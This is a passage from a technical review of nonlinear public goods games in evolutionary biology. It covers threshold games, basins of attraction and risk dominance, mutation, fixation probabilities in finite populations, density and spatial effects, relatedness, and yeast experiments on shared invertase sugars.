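With a fixed threshold, the highest cost of producing at which producers and non-producers can coexist in groups of every size is 0.368 of the benefit for a threshold of two and 0.271 for a threshold of three. These limits come from the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when a player has many companions who each produce with a small probability. By contrast, Nöldeke and Peña note that Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in 1984 that when the threshold is proportional to group size, no positive cost allows a mixture in groups of every size.

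With a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, a mixture thus exists however large the group is. In very large groups, the stable mixture has about 3.31 producers per group on average and the unstable one about 1.09, so both frequencies fall as 1/n. The success rate at the stable mixture falls from 91 per cent in groups of five towards 64 per cent in very large ones. Nöldeke and Peña prove that it falls with group size for every threshold above one.

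The Poisson limit gives the number of producers that large groups approach, but not whether they approach it from above or below. Nöldeke and Peña show that, in sufficiently large groups, the mean number of producers increases with group size if the cost is low enough and decreases otherwise. This contradicts the result of Hindriks and Pancs (2002), who incorrectly assumed that the error of the approximation was also negligible for this question.

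## Starting points, mutation and finite populations

When groups of five need three producers to obtain a benefit of 1, and producing has a cost of 0.2, a population can end up with either no producers or 76 per cent producers. In the replicator equation, the starting frequency determines which of these states the population reaches, and it then stays there for ever. In real populations, mutation and chance differences in reproduction can move a population out of a stable state.

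### Basins and risk dominance

The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting frequencies that lead to it, and unstable rest points form its boundaries. In this game the boundary between the two basins is at a producer frequency of 0.24, so the mixture's basin is three times as large as the other one. This makes the mixture the likelier outcome only if all starting frequencies are equally likely. Producers that arise by mutation among non-producers start near zero, far outside the mixture's basin.

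Game theorists often choose between two equilibria by risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in a 1988 book. It identifies the equilibrium that players would settle on if they were unsure what the others would do. When players interact in pairs, the risk-dominant strategy earns more against a partner who plays either strategy with probability 1/2, and it always has the larger basin of attraction. Bukowski and Miękisz show that in groups of three, the risk-dominant strategy need not have the larger basin.

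Their example has payoffs a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, where b and c do not stand for benefit and cost. An individual playing the first strategy earns a if both its companions play it too, and nothing otherwise. An individual playing the second strategy earns c if both companions also play the second, b if only one does, and nothing if neither does. If the first strategy is producing, the gains from producing are (−c, −b, a) = (−3, −1, 4), and

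β(x) = −3(1−x)² − 2x(1−x) + 4x² = 3x² + 4x − 3.

The only interior rest point, x = 0.535, is unstable, so the all-producer state has the smaller basin of attraction, 46.5 per cent of the line.

Risk dominance takes a different route. Suppose a player thinks that both companions will do the same thing, that they will both produce with probability z, and that every value of z is equally likely. Producing pays if a·z > c·(1−z), which is true for a fraction a/(a+c) = 4/7 of the possible values of z. All players reason like this, so each now expects every companion to produce with probability 4/7, independently of the other. Producing is the better reply if β(4/7) is positive, which works out as

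a³ > 2abc + c³.

Youngse Kim derived this criterion in 1996. In the example it reads 64 > 51, so producing is risk-dominant despite its smaller basin.

The size of the basin depends on whether the unstable rest point is below 1/2, whereas risk dominance here depends on whether it is below 4/7. In pairs the rest point is c/(a+c), which is below a/(a+c) whenever it is below 1/2, so the two tests agree. (Some biologists, including Hauert and McAvoy, use "risk dominance" simply to mean the larger basin.)

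### Mutation

Suppose that with probability μ an update is a mutation, in which a randomly chosen individual switches to the other type, and that otherwise selection acts as before. Mutation then adds producers at a rate μ(1−x) and removes them at a rate μx. The result is the replicator–mutator equation:

dx/dt = (1−μ)·x(1−x)β(x) + μ(1−2x).

At x = 0 the right-hand side is μ, and at x = 1 it is −μ, so neither pure state is a rest point any longer. Mutation always pushes the population towards x = 1/2, because more individuals of the common type are available to switch. (The equation measures time in units that absorb the selection strength w, so μ in the last term is the mutation rate relative to w. At w = 0.1, a value of 0.01 corresponds to about one switch per thousand individuals per generation.)

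Hauert and McAvoy apply this to their game in which the multiplication factor changes from r − a with one producer to r + a with a full group. With n = 8, r = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, the rest points are:

| a | Stable states without mutation | Stable states with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 1.3 | 0 and 1, barrier at 0.83 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0 and 1, barrier at 0.63 | 0.016 and 0.97, barrier at 0.64 |

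For a between 1 and about 1.42, mutation reduces the possible outcomes from two to one. At a = 1.3, a population of only producers would be stable without mutation, but its basin of attraction is narrow and producers gain little there. Mutation adds enough non-producers to push the frequency of producers below the barrier, and it falls to 2 per cent. At a = 1.42, a stable and an unstable rest point appear together in a saddle-node bifurcation, and above this value the outcome again depends on the starting point.

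Mutation can also remove the state without producers. In the threshold game where three of five players must produce and the cost is 0.2, selection against rare producers is weak enough that a mutation rate above about 0.019 carries the population over the barrier from any starting point. At μ = 0.02, the only rest point has 72 per cent producers. Such rates are high for genes, but people who learn from one another may well try the other behaviour this often.

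### The chance of taking over

In a finite population, a type can disappear by chance even where selection favours it. Without mutation it cannot come back, so a population of N individuals always ends up with producers only or non-producers only. A useful measure is therefore the fixation probability, the chance that the descendants or imitators of a single individual take over the population. If payoffs make no difference, this probability is 1/N for every individual.

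For both the birth–death and the imitation process, the probability of losing a producer divided by that of gaining one is e^(−wβ_i), where β_i is the gradient of selection with i producers in the population. A single producer then takes over with probability

ρ_P = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−w(β_1 + … + β_i))), summed over i from 1 to N−1.

In the linear game with n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and N = 200, a producer's expected payoff minus a non-producer's, β_i, is −0.412 for any number of producers i. At selection strength w = 0.1, a single producer therefore has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of taking over the population, compared with 1 in 200 for a neutral type.

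For weak selection, the formula becomes

ρ_P ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) · Σ (N−i)·β_i.

The weights N − i are largest when producers are rare, because every takeover starts there and most attempts fail early. In a large population the weighted average of x is one third. If β is a straight line, its weighted average is therefore β(1/3), and a single producer is more likely to take over than a neutral type exactly when β(1/3) is positive. With increasing returns, this requires the unstable rest point to lie below one third.

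Martin Nowak and colleagues found this one-third rule for pairwise games in 2004. It also holds in Hauert and McAvoy's model because the model's gradient is a straight line for groups of any size. With n = 8 and r = 7, the unstable rest point falls below one third when a exceeds 3. A single non-producer among producers is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant only if the rest point is above two thirds, so between one third and two thirds neither type readily replaces the other. With diminishing returns the inequalities reverse, and a single producer beats the neutral benchmark only if the stable mixture contains more than one third producers.

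The rule holds only in large populations. Hauert and McAvoy's condition for finite N is 3r + a > 3n(N−1)/(N−n). For the same game, this gives a > 3.17 at N = 1,000 but a > 4.83 at N = 100.

For other benefit functions, the same weighted average gives a condition on the benefits themselves. In a large population under weak selection, and with b(0) = 0, a single producer does better than neutral if

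b(1) + b(2) + … + b(n) > c·n(n+1)/2.

In groups of five, with a benefit of 1 when at least k members produce, a producer is at least as likely to take over as a neutral type if the cost is no higher than 0.33 for k = 1, 0.20 for k = 3 and 0.07 for k = 5. With k = 3 and a cost of 0.2, a producer is only as likely to take over as a neutral type, even though the unstable rest point, at 0.24, is well below one third. The position of that rest point alone doesn't account for this, because selection also turns against producers when their frequency is above 0.76.

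Results for weak selection also may not hold under strong selection. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, proved that as w increases, a fixation probability can only rise, only fall, or rise to a single peak and then fall. A type that does worse than neutral under weak selection therefore also does worse under strong selection, but a type that does better under weak selection can easily do worse under strong selection. In the threshold game at a cost of 0.1, a lone producer does better than neutral when w is small, but when w is large its descendants almost never spread past the frequencies at which producers earn less than non-producers.

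If mutations are so rare that each mutant has vanished or taken over before the next one appears, the population switches between the two pure states. It spends a fraction ρ_P/(ρ_P + ρ_N) of its time with producers only, where ρ_N is the fixation probability of a single non-producer. The ratio ρ_P/ρ_N is e^(w(β_1 + … + β_(N−1))), and in a large population the sum is close to N·Φ(1), where Φ is the integral of β from the section on rest points. Producers therefore prevail in the long run if

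b(n) − b(0) > n·c.

The only benefit value in this condition is that of a full group. Linear, concave, convex and sigmoid goods that give a full group the same benefit therefore have the same critical cost. In Hauert and McAvoy's model the condition is r + a > n.

In the three-player game of Bukowski and Miękisz, non-producers have the larger basin of attraction, but producers are risk-dominant. Φ(1) is zero, so under rare mutation and weak selection a finite population spends about the same time in each state. Kim had already shown that criteria that agree in two-player games can disagree in games with more players.

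### How long a mixture lasts

All this assumes that a mutant quickly takes over or dies out. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, calculated how long a takeover takes in pairwise games. A neutral mutant that takes over needs N(N−1) steps on average, or about N generations. In any given game, a producer that takes over needs the same average time as a non-producer that does, even if their chances of taking over differ greatly. Takeovers are fast in large populations if at least one pure state is an ESS. If the only ESS is a mixture, the time grows exponentially with N.

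Wu and colleagues studied a strategy whose advantage shrinks as it spreads but never becomes a disadvantage. In a population of ten under weak selection, a successful mutant with this strategy spread through the whole population more slowly than a neutral one, despite its advantage. The delay was greater in groups of eight than in groups of four or two.

A mixture of producers and non-producers lasts because chance has to work against selection. To move the population from x₁ to x₂ against selection, chance has to overcome the sum of all the β_i in between, multiplied by w. In a large population this sum is N times the drop in Φ, so the average persistence time grows as

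e^(w·N·ΔΦ),

where ΔΦ is the drop from the mixture to the nearest way out. The way out is either a pure state or, if there is one, the unstable rest point on the way to it. Population size and selection strength thus enter the exponent only as the product wN. For groups of five with a threshold of three:

| Cost c | Mixture | How it usually ends in a large population | ΔΦ | Increase in persistence time when wN rises by 100 |
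|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.848 | producers only | 0.0097 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.760 | producers only | 0.0294 | 19-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.662 | no producers | 0.0161 | 5-fold |
| 0.35 | 0.592 | no producers | 0.0031 | 1.4-fold |

At w = 0.1 and a cost of 0.2, the exponential factor is only 19 in a population of 1,000, but about 6 × 10¹² in a population of 10,000. Such a mixture is practically permanent in a large microbial culture but may be short-lived in a small group of animals.

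A mixture does not last longest when the cost is low. At a cost of 0.1, non-producers make up only 15 per cent of the population, so chance can eliminate them fairly easily. A single new non-producer can then restore the mixture, because non-producers have an advantage when rare. At a cost of 0.3, chance more often eliminates the producers, and a single new producer rarely brings them back.

The volunteer's dilemma has no such barrier. In groups of five with a cost of 0.2, ΔΦ is 0.107, so raising wN by 100 multiplies the persistence time by about 44,000. If producers disappear, a lone producer that later appears gains 0.8, and at w = 0.1 its lineage has about an 8 per cent chance of escaping early loss.

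Hauert and McAvoy calculated how much time their populations spend in each state for w between 0.01 and 100. Under weak selection, populations are nearly always mixed if μ = 1/N, because mutation keeps supplying both types, and nearly always uniform if μ is well below 1/N². Under strong selection with strongly diminishing returns, they stay mixed even at the lowest mutation rate considered, 1/N³. The condition for "rare" mutation fails in this case because a mutant's descendants coexist with the other type almost indefinitely.

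Converting model time into days requires real rates of birth and death. *Extinction rates in tumour public goods games* (Gerlee and Altrock, 2017) models two cell types in a growing tumour with limited space. Once the tumour is full, a cell can divide only where another has died. This slows selection, multiplying its speed by the death rate divided by the mean birth rate. In one example, production lowers a cell's growth rate by 0.1 per hour and cells die at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Producers take 57 hours to fall from 75 to 1 per cent under the replicator equation, but roughly 650 hours in the model with limited space.

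The accuracy of the replicator equation's timing depends on the cells. From earlier experiments with breast cancer cells in mice, Gerlee and Altrock estimated 0.684 births and 0.596 deaths per day for a clone that produces the growth factor IL-11. Two other clones had similar ratios, so the equation gives about the right timing for them. In cell cultures, birth rates are often ten times the death rates, and the equation then predicts change that is far too fast. Gerlee and Altrock's model is deterministic and has a linear benefit, so its times show how quickly selection removes producers, not how long it takes for one type to be lost by chance.

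### When the group is a large part of the population

In small populations, selection itself can change direction, because individuals draw their companions without replacement. In the linear game, the gradient corrected for this is positive only if

r > n(N−1)/(N−n).

For groups of ten this gives:

| Population size N | 10 | 11 | 20 | 55 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor r that producers need | none is enough | 100 | 19 | 12 | 11 | 10.1 |

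In Pacheco and colleagues' example, where r = 12, producers spread in populations of more than 55 and decline in smaller ones. At exactly 55, selection is neutral, so the chance that producers take over equals their share of the population.

They then add a threshold of five producers to the same game. In a population of ten, producers always lose. At N = 20, producers have an advantage only near x = 0.5, which gives two interior rest points, an unstable lower one and a stable upper one. In a very large population only the lower one remains. Pacheco and colleagues write that the upper point has disappeared by N = 40, but by their own formula it remains until N = 55. When nearly everyone produces, every group exceeds the threshold, so the linear condition applies and non-producers still have a small advantage there.

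With r = 8, less than the group size, producers have no advantage at any frequency until the population reaches a critical size. Two interior rest points then appear together. Souza and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied group size instead of population size. In a population of 50, with a threshold of five and shared costs, producers had an advantage over a narrower range of frequencies in groups of 20 than in groups of 10, and the range was narrower still in groups of 40.

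In the extreme case where the group is the whole population (n = N), selection removes producers even if producing raises their own payoff. For example, suppose eight individuals share a linear good with r = 10. Switching to producing adds 1.25c to everyone's benefit and so raises one's own payoff by 0.25c. Losing a producer is still e^(wc) times as likely as gaining one at every frequency, and Hauert and McAvoy show that this ratio does not depend on the shape of the benefit either.

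If w·c = 1, a single producer takes over such a population with a probability of 0.0006, compared with 0.125 for a neutral type. A single non-producer among seven producers takes over with a probability of 0.63, and everyone's payoff then falls from 9c to zero.

An individual that stops producing loses 0.25c, but each of its competitors loses 1.25c, so it ends up with a higher payoff than they do. W. D. Hamilton described this effect of spite in 1970. In larger populations, most competitors are in other groups, so they are not harmed.

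Souza and colleagues apply this to the Amish, whose whole community helps build a church and then uses it. Their model predicts that cooperation will fail in such a case. They suggest that community enforcement, which the model leaves out, often keeps people contributing.

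## Changing population size, local groups and a third strategy

So far, producers and non-producers have met in random groups of a fixed size, regardless of population density. In nature, groups shrink when individuals become scarce, neighbours interact more often than strangers, and individuals may have more than two options. Adding any one of these features to the model means that only some of the earlier results still hold.

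### When payoffs set the density

If the shared good helps individuals to reproduce, a population with many producers becomes denser, and its groups become larger. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, built this feedback into the linear game, and Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, worked out its long-run states. Let u and v be the fractions of the available space that producers and non-producers occupy, and z = 1 − u − v the fraction that is empty. Then

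du/dt = u · (z·(g + W_C) − δ) and dv/dt = v · (z·(g + W_D) − δ),

where g is a baseline birth rate, δ the death rate, and W_C and W_D the mean payoffs of the two types. Each of a group's n places holds a producer with probability u, a non-producer with probability v, and nobody otherwise. Those present share the pool equally, and an individual without companions plays no game. With c = 1, the payoff difference between the types is

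β(z) = (r/n) · (1 − z^n)/(1 − z) − 1 − (r−1) · z^(n−1),

and the fraction of producers among the individuals, x = u/(u+v), changes according to

dx/dt = z · x(1−x) · β(z).

The replicator equation still holds with an extra factor z, but its gradient β now depends on population density instead of the mix of types. In a full habitat, β is r/n − 1, as in the linear game. If r is above 2, β becomes positive below a critical density. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* describes this density as the point where the average group size drops below r. When non-producers spread, payoffs and births fall, the population density drops, and the smaller groups favour producers again.

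For groups of up to eight and a baseline birth rate of 1, the outcomes are:

| Death rate | Low r | Intermediate r | High r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | below 2.55: non-producers only | 2.55 to 7.10: both types | above 7.10: producers only |
| 1.2 | below 2.37: extinction | 2.37 to 6.53: both types | above 6.53: producers only |

At r = 3 and a death rate of 1.2, for example, the population fills 31 per cent of the space and 40 per cent of its members are producers. If group size were fixed at eight, producers would disappear for any r below 8. Producers and non-producers can therefore coexist without a nonlinear benefit when population size can change.

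The higher death rate exceeds the baseline birth rate, so the population cannot survive without the good. If the population starts too sparse or with too few producers, it dies out at any r. This extinction is deterministic and doesn't depend on the chance events that remove a type from a population of fixed size.

Because the state now has two variables, x and z, it can also oscillate. Just above r = 2.37 the population spirals into the mixture, and from about r = 3.52 it approaches the mixture without oscillating. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli added in a correction that the two types can oscillate for ever when r is just below the value at which the mixture becomes stable. This range of r is tiny. In one example with groups of eight, the cycle exists at r = 2.76 and the mixture is stable above r = 2.767.

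Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, added movement through space to the same model and found that dense patches of producers can form and sustain populations that would die out if well mixed. Patches form more readily if producers move towards each other or non-producers avoid each other. When non-producers chase producers, or producers flee from non-producers, densities even out and extinction becomes more likely.

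### When density is an outside condition

Population size matters much less if it affects both types equally and leaves the group size alone. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, let each type grow logistically towards a carrying capacity K, at a rate that rises along an S-curve with the fraction of producers nearby. If both types die at the same rate, their equations give

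dx/dt = x(1−x) · (1 − Y/K) · (G_P − G_N),

where Y is the population size and G_P and G_N are the birth rates of producers and non-producers without crowding. The factor 1 − Y/K changes only the speed, so the rest points and their stability are those of a population of constant size.

Group size is then a separate parameter. For one of their examples, the benefit is (1+e²)/(1+e^(2−5j/n)) with j producers in a group of n, and the cost is 0.5. Their formulas give:

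| Group size n | Long-run state |
|---|---|
| up to 5 | producers only |
| 6 to 10 | a mixture from any start |
| 11 to 20 | no producers or a mixture, depending on the start |
| 21 or more | no producers |

If groups of 15 contain both producers and non-producers and then grow to 25, producers disappear. A few new producers cannot spread again until the groups have shrunk to ten. Kimmel and colleagues calculate the benefit from the average number of producers, which makes little difference here. Averaging the benefit over random groups instead moves the last boundary from 20 to 19. The other boundaries do not change, because near x = 0 and x = 1 almost all groups have the same composition.

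Kimmel and colleagues also let the two types have neighbourhoods of different sizes. If producers share with fewer neighbours than non-producers do, each pure state is less likely to be stable, and coexistence becomes more common.

Károlyi and Scheuring studied density in the threshold game. In their model, the habitat has a fixed number of sites, and an offspring survives only if it lands on an empty one. At a death rate of δ, a fraction 1 − δ of the sites is occupied, regardless of how many individuals produce. Groups consist of n sites, and an empty site, like a non-producer, contributes nothing. The rest points therefore solve the same equation as before, M = c, with x replaced by x(1−δ), the fraction of sites that hold a producer.

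In the game where three of five must produce at a cost of 0.2, the rest points were 0.240 and 0.760. They now give the following stable states with producers:

| Death rate δ | Stable state with producers |
|---|---|
| below 0.24 | a mixture with x = 0.760/(1−δ) |
| 0.24 to 0.76 | producers only |
| above 0.76 | none |

The producers' share rises as the population thins, from 76 per cent in a full habitat to 84 per cent at δ = 0.1 and 100 per cent at δ = 0.24. Beyond δ = 0.76, too few groups contain three individuals, and producers vanish abruptly. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest that an increase in producers could serve as an early warning of such a collapse, and that laboratory microbes could test the prediction. (Their printed formula for the highest sustainable cost lacks the binomial coefficient.)

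In simulations where group size varied at random around 12, more variation raised the share of producers as long as the smallest possible group could still reach the threshold, and lowered it once some groups were too small to reach it.

### Groups of neighbours

Cells in a tissue share molecules with whichever cells are nearby, so neighbouring producers interact repeatedly. Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, simulated this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose opposite edges join. A molecule reached all cells within D steps, which made a group of 2D(D+1) + 1 cells, or 25 for D = 3. In some runs the molecule worked equally well over the whole range, and in others its effect faded with distance. Each cell compared its payoff only with that of one of its four direct neighbours and could copy that neighbour's strategy. Each result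 is the average of ten runs, taken over the last 200 of 1,000 generations.

With a linear benefit, one type always died out. With a steep sigmoid benefit, producers and non-producers coexisted over a wide range of costs and inflection points. Strictly diminishing returns led to coexistence only in a narrow range of parameters, and only if the molecule's effect faded with distance. Otherwise, the way the effect faded made little difference.

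Archetti explains the difference by considering the border between a cluster of producers and a cluster of non-producers. About half of the cells within reach of the border are producers, regardless of how common producers are in the whole population. Selection there depends on how much one more producer adds to the benefit of a half-and-half group. In Archetti's example, groups have 20 cells, the steepness is 10 and the cost is 0.1. If nine of a cell's 19 companions produce, another producer adds 0.12 with the inflection at h = 0.5, but less than 0.02 with h = 0.1 or h = 0.9. Only the first gain exceeds the cost, so producers can hold the border only with the sigmoid benefit. The argument applies to a single cluster, and Archetti concedes that it fails for more complicated arrangements.

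Producers and non-producers can still coexist on the grid under a sigmoid benefit, as they can in a well-mixed population. However, diminishing returns no longer guarantee a stable mixture at intermediate costs. Neighbours on the grid also share many group members, and Károlyi and Scheuring point out that comparisons within the same group favour non-producers. They expect real populations to lie between the extremes of within-group comparison and a well-mixed population.

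### Networks and mixed group sizes

Individuals may also belong to several groups of different sizes. Llabrés and colleagues combined pairs and groups of three, with a fraction q of all games in groups of three. Both use the synergy-and-discounting benefit, with the factor w₂ in pairs and w₃ in groups of three. In a well-mixed population with c = 1, the gradient is

β(x) = (1−q) · [(r/2)·(1 + (w₂−1)x) − 1] + q · [(r/3)·(1 + (w₃−1)x)² − 1].

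A mixture of any two group sizes provably has at most two interior rest points. There is at most one if returns diminish at both sizes or increase at both. Two can occur if returns diminish at one size and increase at the other.

The signs of the gains still reveal this. A game in pairs with gains d_0 and d_1 has the same gradient as one in groups of three with gains d_0, (d_0+d_1)/2 and d_1, so both kinds of game fit into one list. Take r = 2.1, w₂ = 0.5, w₃ = 3 and q = 0.1. The pairs contribute 0.05, −0.2125 and −0.475, and the groups of three −0.3, 1.1 and 5.3. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these combine to

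0.015, −0.081, 0.103.

The signs are + − +, and β has a stable mixture at x = 0.09 and an unstable one at 0.60. A population that starts between 0 and 60 per cent producers settles at 9 per cent, while one that starts above 60 per cent ends with producers only. Neither game alone could have these two stable states.

Llabrés and colleagues then placed 2,400 players on hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two individuals. When all players belonged to the same number of pairs and the same number of groups of three, the results followed the replicator equation closely. They attribute this to the update rule, in which players compare payoffs with a member of one of their groups, and warn that regular networks do not always behave this way.

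In scale-free hypergraphs, a few players, the hubs, belong to many more groups than the rest. Producers needed a lower r to spread in these hypergraphs, and in some cases two different mixtures were stable alongside a pure state. The outcome depended on the producers' starting positions as well as their starting frequency. When 5 per cent of players produced at the start, producers took over at a much lower r if they started in the hubs than if they started in the least connected positions.

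### Relatives in the same group

Limited dispersal also makes neighbours relatives. Weighting the companions' benefits by relatedness R, as in the volunteer's dilemma, works for any public good. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations*, add these weighted benefits to each gain from producing, which becomes

(1 + R(n−1))·Δb_i − c.

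Relatedness thus acts on a public good exactly like a lower cost. The interior rest points solve

M(x) = c/(1 + R(n−1)),

and all the earlier classifications hold with this reduced cost. In the five-player game with a threshold of three, R = 0.25 halves the effective cost. At a cost of 0.2, the stable mixture rises from 76 to 85 per cent producers, and the share that producers need at the start falls from 24 to 15 per cent. The highest cost at which a mixture exists doubles to 0.75. In the linear game with n = 5 and r = 3, producers take over if R exceeds 1/6.

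This result holds only if R is a scaled relatedness, which competition for space among relatives reduces, sometimes to zero. The trait must also be a probability of producing that evolves in small steps. If individuals always or never produce, relatives tend to be of the same type, so the number of producers among one's companions no longer follows the binomial distribution.

### Staying out of the game

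A third strategy can prevent the population from settling. In the optional public goods game, which Hauert, De Monte, Hofbauer and Sigmund analysed in 2002, loners stay out of the group and earn a fixed payoff σ, which is more than non-producers earn among themselves but less than the (r−1)c that producers earn among themselves. If only one member of a sample wants to play, that member also earns σ.

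Let z be the fraction of loners and f the fraction of producers among those who participate. Hauert and colleagues, in their 2004 survey of the model, write the replicator equation as

df/dt = c · f(1−f) · β(z)

dz/dt = (σ − (r−1)c·f) · z(1−z)(1 − z^(n−1)).

Here β(z) is the same function as in the ecological game, because a loner leaves a place in the group empty. Non-producers have the highest payoff when most individuals produce, and loners have the highest payoff when most are non-producers. When most are loners, the remaining groups are small and producers have the highest payoff, provided that r is above 2.

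For r > 2 there is one interior rest point, at f = σ/((r−1)c) and the value of z where β(z) = 0. All other trajectories with all three types present are closed loops around it. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = σ = 1, the rest point has 27 per cent producers, 27 per cent non-producers and 46 per cent loners, and small loops around it take about 18 units of time. For r ≤ 2, producers may briefly increase once, but the population always returns to loners only.

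The interior rest point is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable, since a disturbed population moves to another loop and stays on it. The replicator equation for two types allows no such loops. The option to leave keeps producers in the population, but each type's average payoff over a loop is σ, the same as a loner's. A more productive good does not raise the producers' share of the participants. In the example, raising r from 3 to 4 lowers f at the rest point from one half to one third.

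### Returns that respond to producers

Cycles can also arise with only two types if the game itself changes. In Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, a group has diminishing returns with probability y and increasing returns otherwise. Each further producer adds 1 − a times as much as the one before in the first case and 1 + a times as much in the second. With c = 1, the model is

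dx/dt = x(1−x) · {(r/n)·[(1−y)(1+ax)^(n−1) + y(1−ax)^(n−1)] − 1}

dy/dt = ε · y(1−y) · [θx − (1−x)].

Producers push the groups towards diminishing returns and non-producers push them back. The parameter θ measures how strongly producers act relative to non-producers, and ε is the speed of the environment. At an interior rest point the second equation requires x = 1/(1+θ), whatever the benefits are. For groups of five with a = 0.5 and θ = 2, their conditions give:

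| Multiplication factor r | Long-run state |
|---|---|
| below 5 | no producers |
| 5 to 5.9 | lasting cycles in x and y |
| 5.9 to 10.4 | one third producers, both kinds of returns |
| 10.4 to 80 | a mixture with more than one third producers, diminishing returns only |
| above 80 | producers only |

These cycles are limit cycles, so the population returns to the same loop after a disturbance. Jiang and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between the sensitivity of the feedback and the speed of evolution. However, ε does not appear in the condition for cycles, and in their simulations it mainly changed how widely y swings and how long the population takes to settle.

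If y is constant, the earlier method applies in full, and the gains change sign at most twice. The feedback removes one of the stable states that this method finds. At r = 4 with increasing returns only, producers take over whenever their initial share is above 11 per cent. With the feedback, they always disappear because returns start to diminish as producers spread.

### Producers who also protect

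*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of producer, the protector, to the linear game. A group with m non-producers suffers a disaster with probability 1 − ρ^m, where ρ is below 1, and each member then loses L. Protectors contribute like ordinary producers and pay a further cost k. If a group has at least M protectors, the probability of disaster falls by a fraction ω for everyone, non-producers included.

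All three types follow the replicator equation. The payoff differences are

ordinary producer − non-producer = r·c/n − c + L(1−ρ)·(E − ω·E_M)

protector − ordinary producer = −k + L·ω·Ψ.

E is the average of ρ^m over an individual's companions, and E_M is the same average counting only cases where at least M companions are protectors. Ψ is the probability that exactly M − 1 companions are protectors, weighted by the risk in those groups. A protector therefore recovers its extra cost only through groups where it brings the number of protectors up to M.

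The main example has n = 5, M = 2, r = 2.3, c = 1, k = 0.4, L = 4 and ρ = 0.25. When only two types are present, the gains from a single switch classify the game as before. For ω = 0.7, the gains for an individual that gives up non-producing are:

| Companions already of the new type | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to ordinary producer | −0.53 | −0.49 | −0.36 | 0.20 | 2.47 |
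| Switch to protector | −0.93 | 1.86 | −0.89 | −0.72 | −0.04 |

The first row changes sign once, from − to +, so ordinary producers take over if they start above 54 per cent and otherwise disappear. The second row has the signs − + −, as in a threshold game, which gives an unstable mixture with 12 per cent protectors and a stable one with 45 per cent.

Ordinary producers cannot invade the stable mixture of protectors and non-producers, because a rare ordinary producer earns 0.42 less than the others. A population of only protectors is never stable, because without non-producers there is no risk to protect against, and ordinary producers save the extra cost. The game has three stable states: all ordinary producers, with a mean payoff of 1.3; the mixture of protectors and non-producers, with about −1.4; and all non-producers, with −4.0. The population's starting composition determines which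 one it reaches.

Better protection (a higher ω) doesn't help protectors become established, because a lone protector cannot reach a quorum of two and loses 0.93 whatever the value of ω. It helps only once protectors are common enough to meet each other. The stable mixture exists if protection removes at least 53 per cent of the risk with a quorum of two, 66 per cent with three and 83 per cent with four.

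## Experiments with yeast and cancer cells

The theory of stable mixtures predicts that producers should increase if they start below a certain share of the population and decrease if they start above it. A culture that keeps both types for a while is weaker evidence, because selection may just be slow. A full test also requires measuring the benefit curve separately, since different curves can lead to the same mixture. Most of the evidence comes from baker's yeast that share an enzyme's products and mouse tumour cells that share a growth factor.

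### Yeast that share sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on glucose. On sucrose, ordinary table sugar, it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. The enzyme stays between the cell membrane and the cell wall, but the sugars it releases can diffuse to other cells. A mutant without the invertase gene spends no resources making the enzyme and can live on these sugars.

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, found that about 99 per cent of the released sugar escapes before the producing cell can take it up. In well-mixed cultures, producers nevertheless invaded populations of non-producers over a wide range of conditions. Non-producers also invaded populations of producers, so the two strains coexisted.

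Gore and colleagues also measured how growth depends on glucose and found strongly diminishing returns. The growth rate rises roughly as the 0.15th power of the concentration, so twice as much glucose increases growth by only 11 per cent. Let ε be the share of the sugar that a producer keeps, and set the benefit in a population of producers only to 1. Their model is then

W_C(x) = (ε + (1−ε)x)^0.15 − c and W_D(x) = ((1−ε)x)^0.15.

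With ε = 0.01, a lone producer gains 0.50 − c, because a little glucose brings a large benefit when there is otherwise none. If everyone else produces, a producer gains only 0.0015 − c. Any cost c between 0.0015 and 0.50 gives one stable mixture of producers and non-producers, with 24 per cent producers at c = 0.005, 10 per cent at 0.01 and 4 per cent at 0.02.

Producers and non-producers can coexist only if producers keep a private share of the glucose and growth responds nonlinearly to glucose. If growth were proportional to glucose, β would equal ε − c at every frequency of producers, and one type would take over. If producers kept no private share, β would equal −c whatever the shape of the growth curve, and non-producers would take over.

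A private share has the same effect as a small group. In random groups of n, the average fraction of producers in a producer's group is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)x, which is the expression above with ε = 1/n. If growth depends on the average composition of the group, a yeast cell that keeps 1 per cent of its sugar is in the same position as a member of a group of 100 that shares everything equally. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from competition experiments alone, so the separate measurement of the leaked sugar matters.

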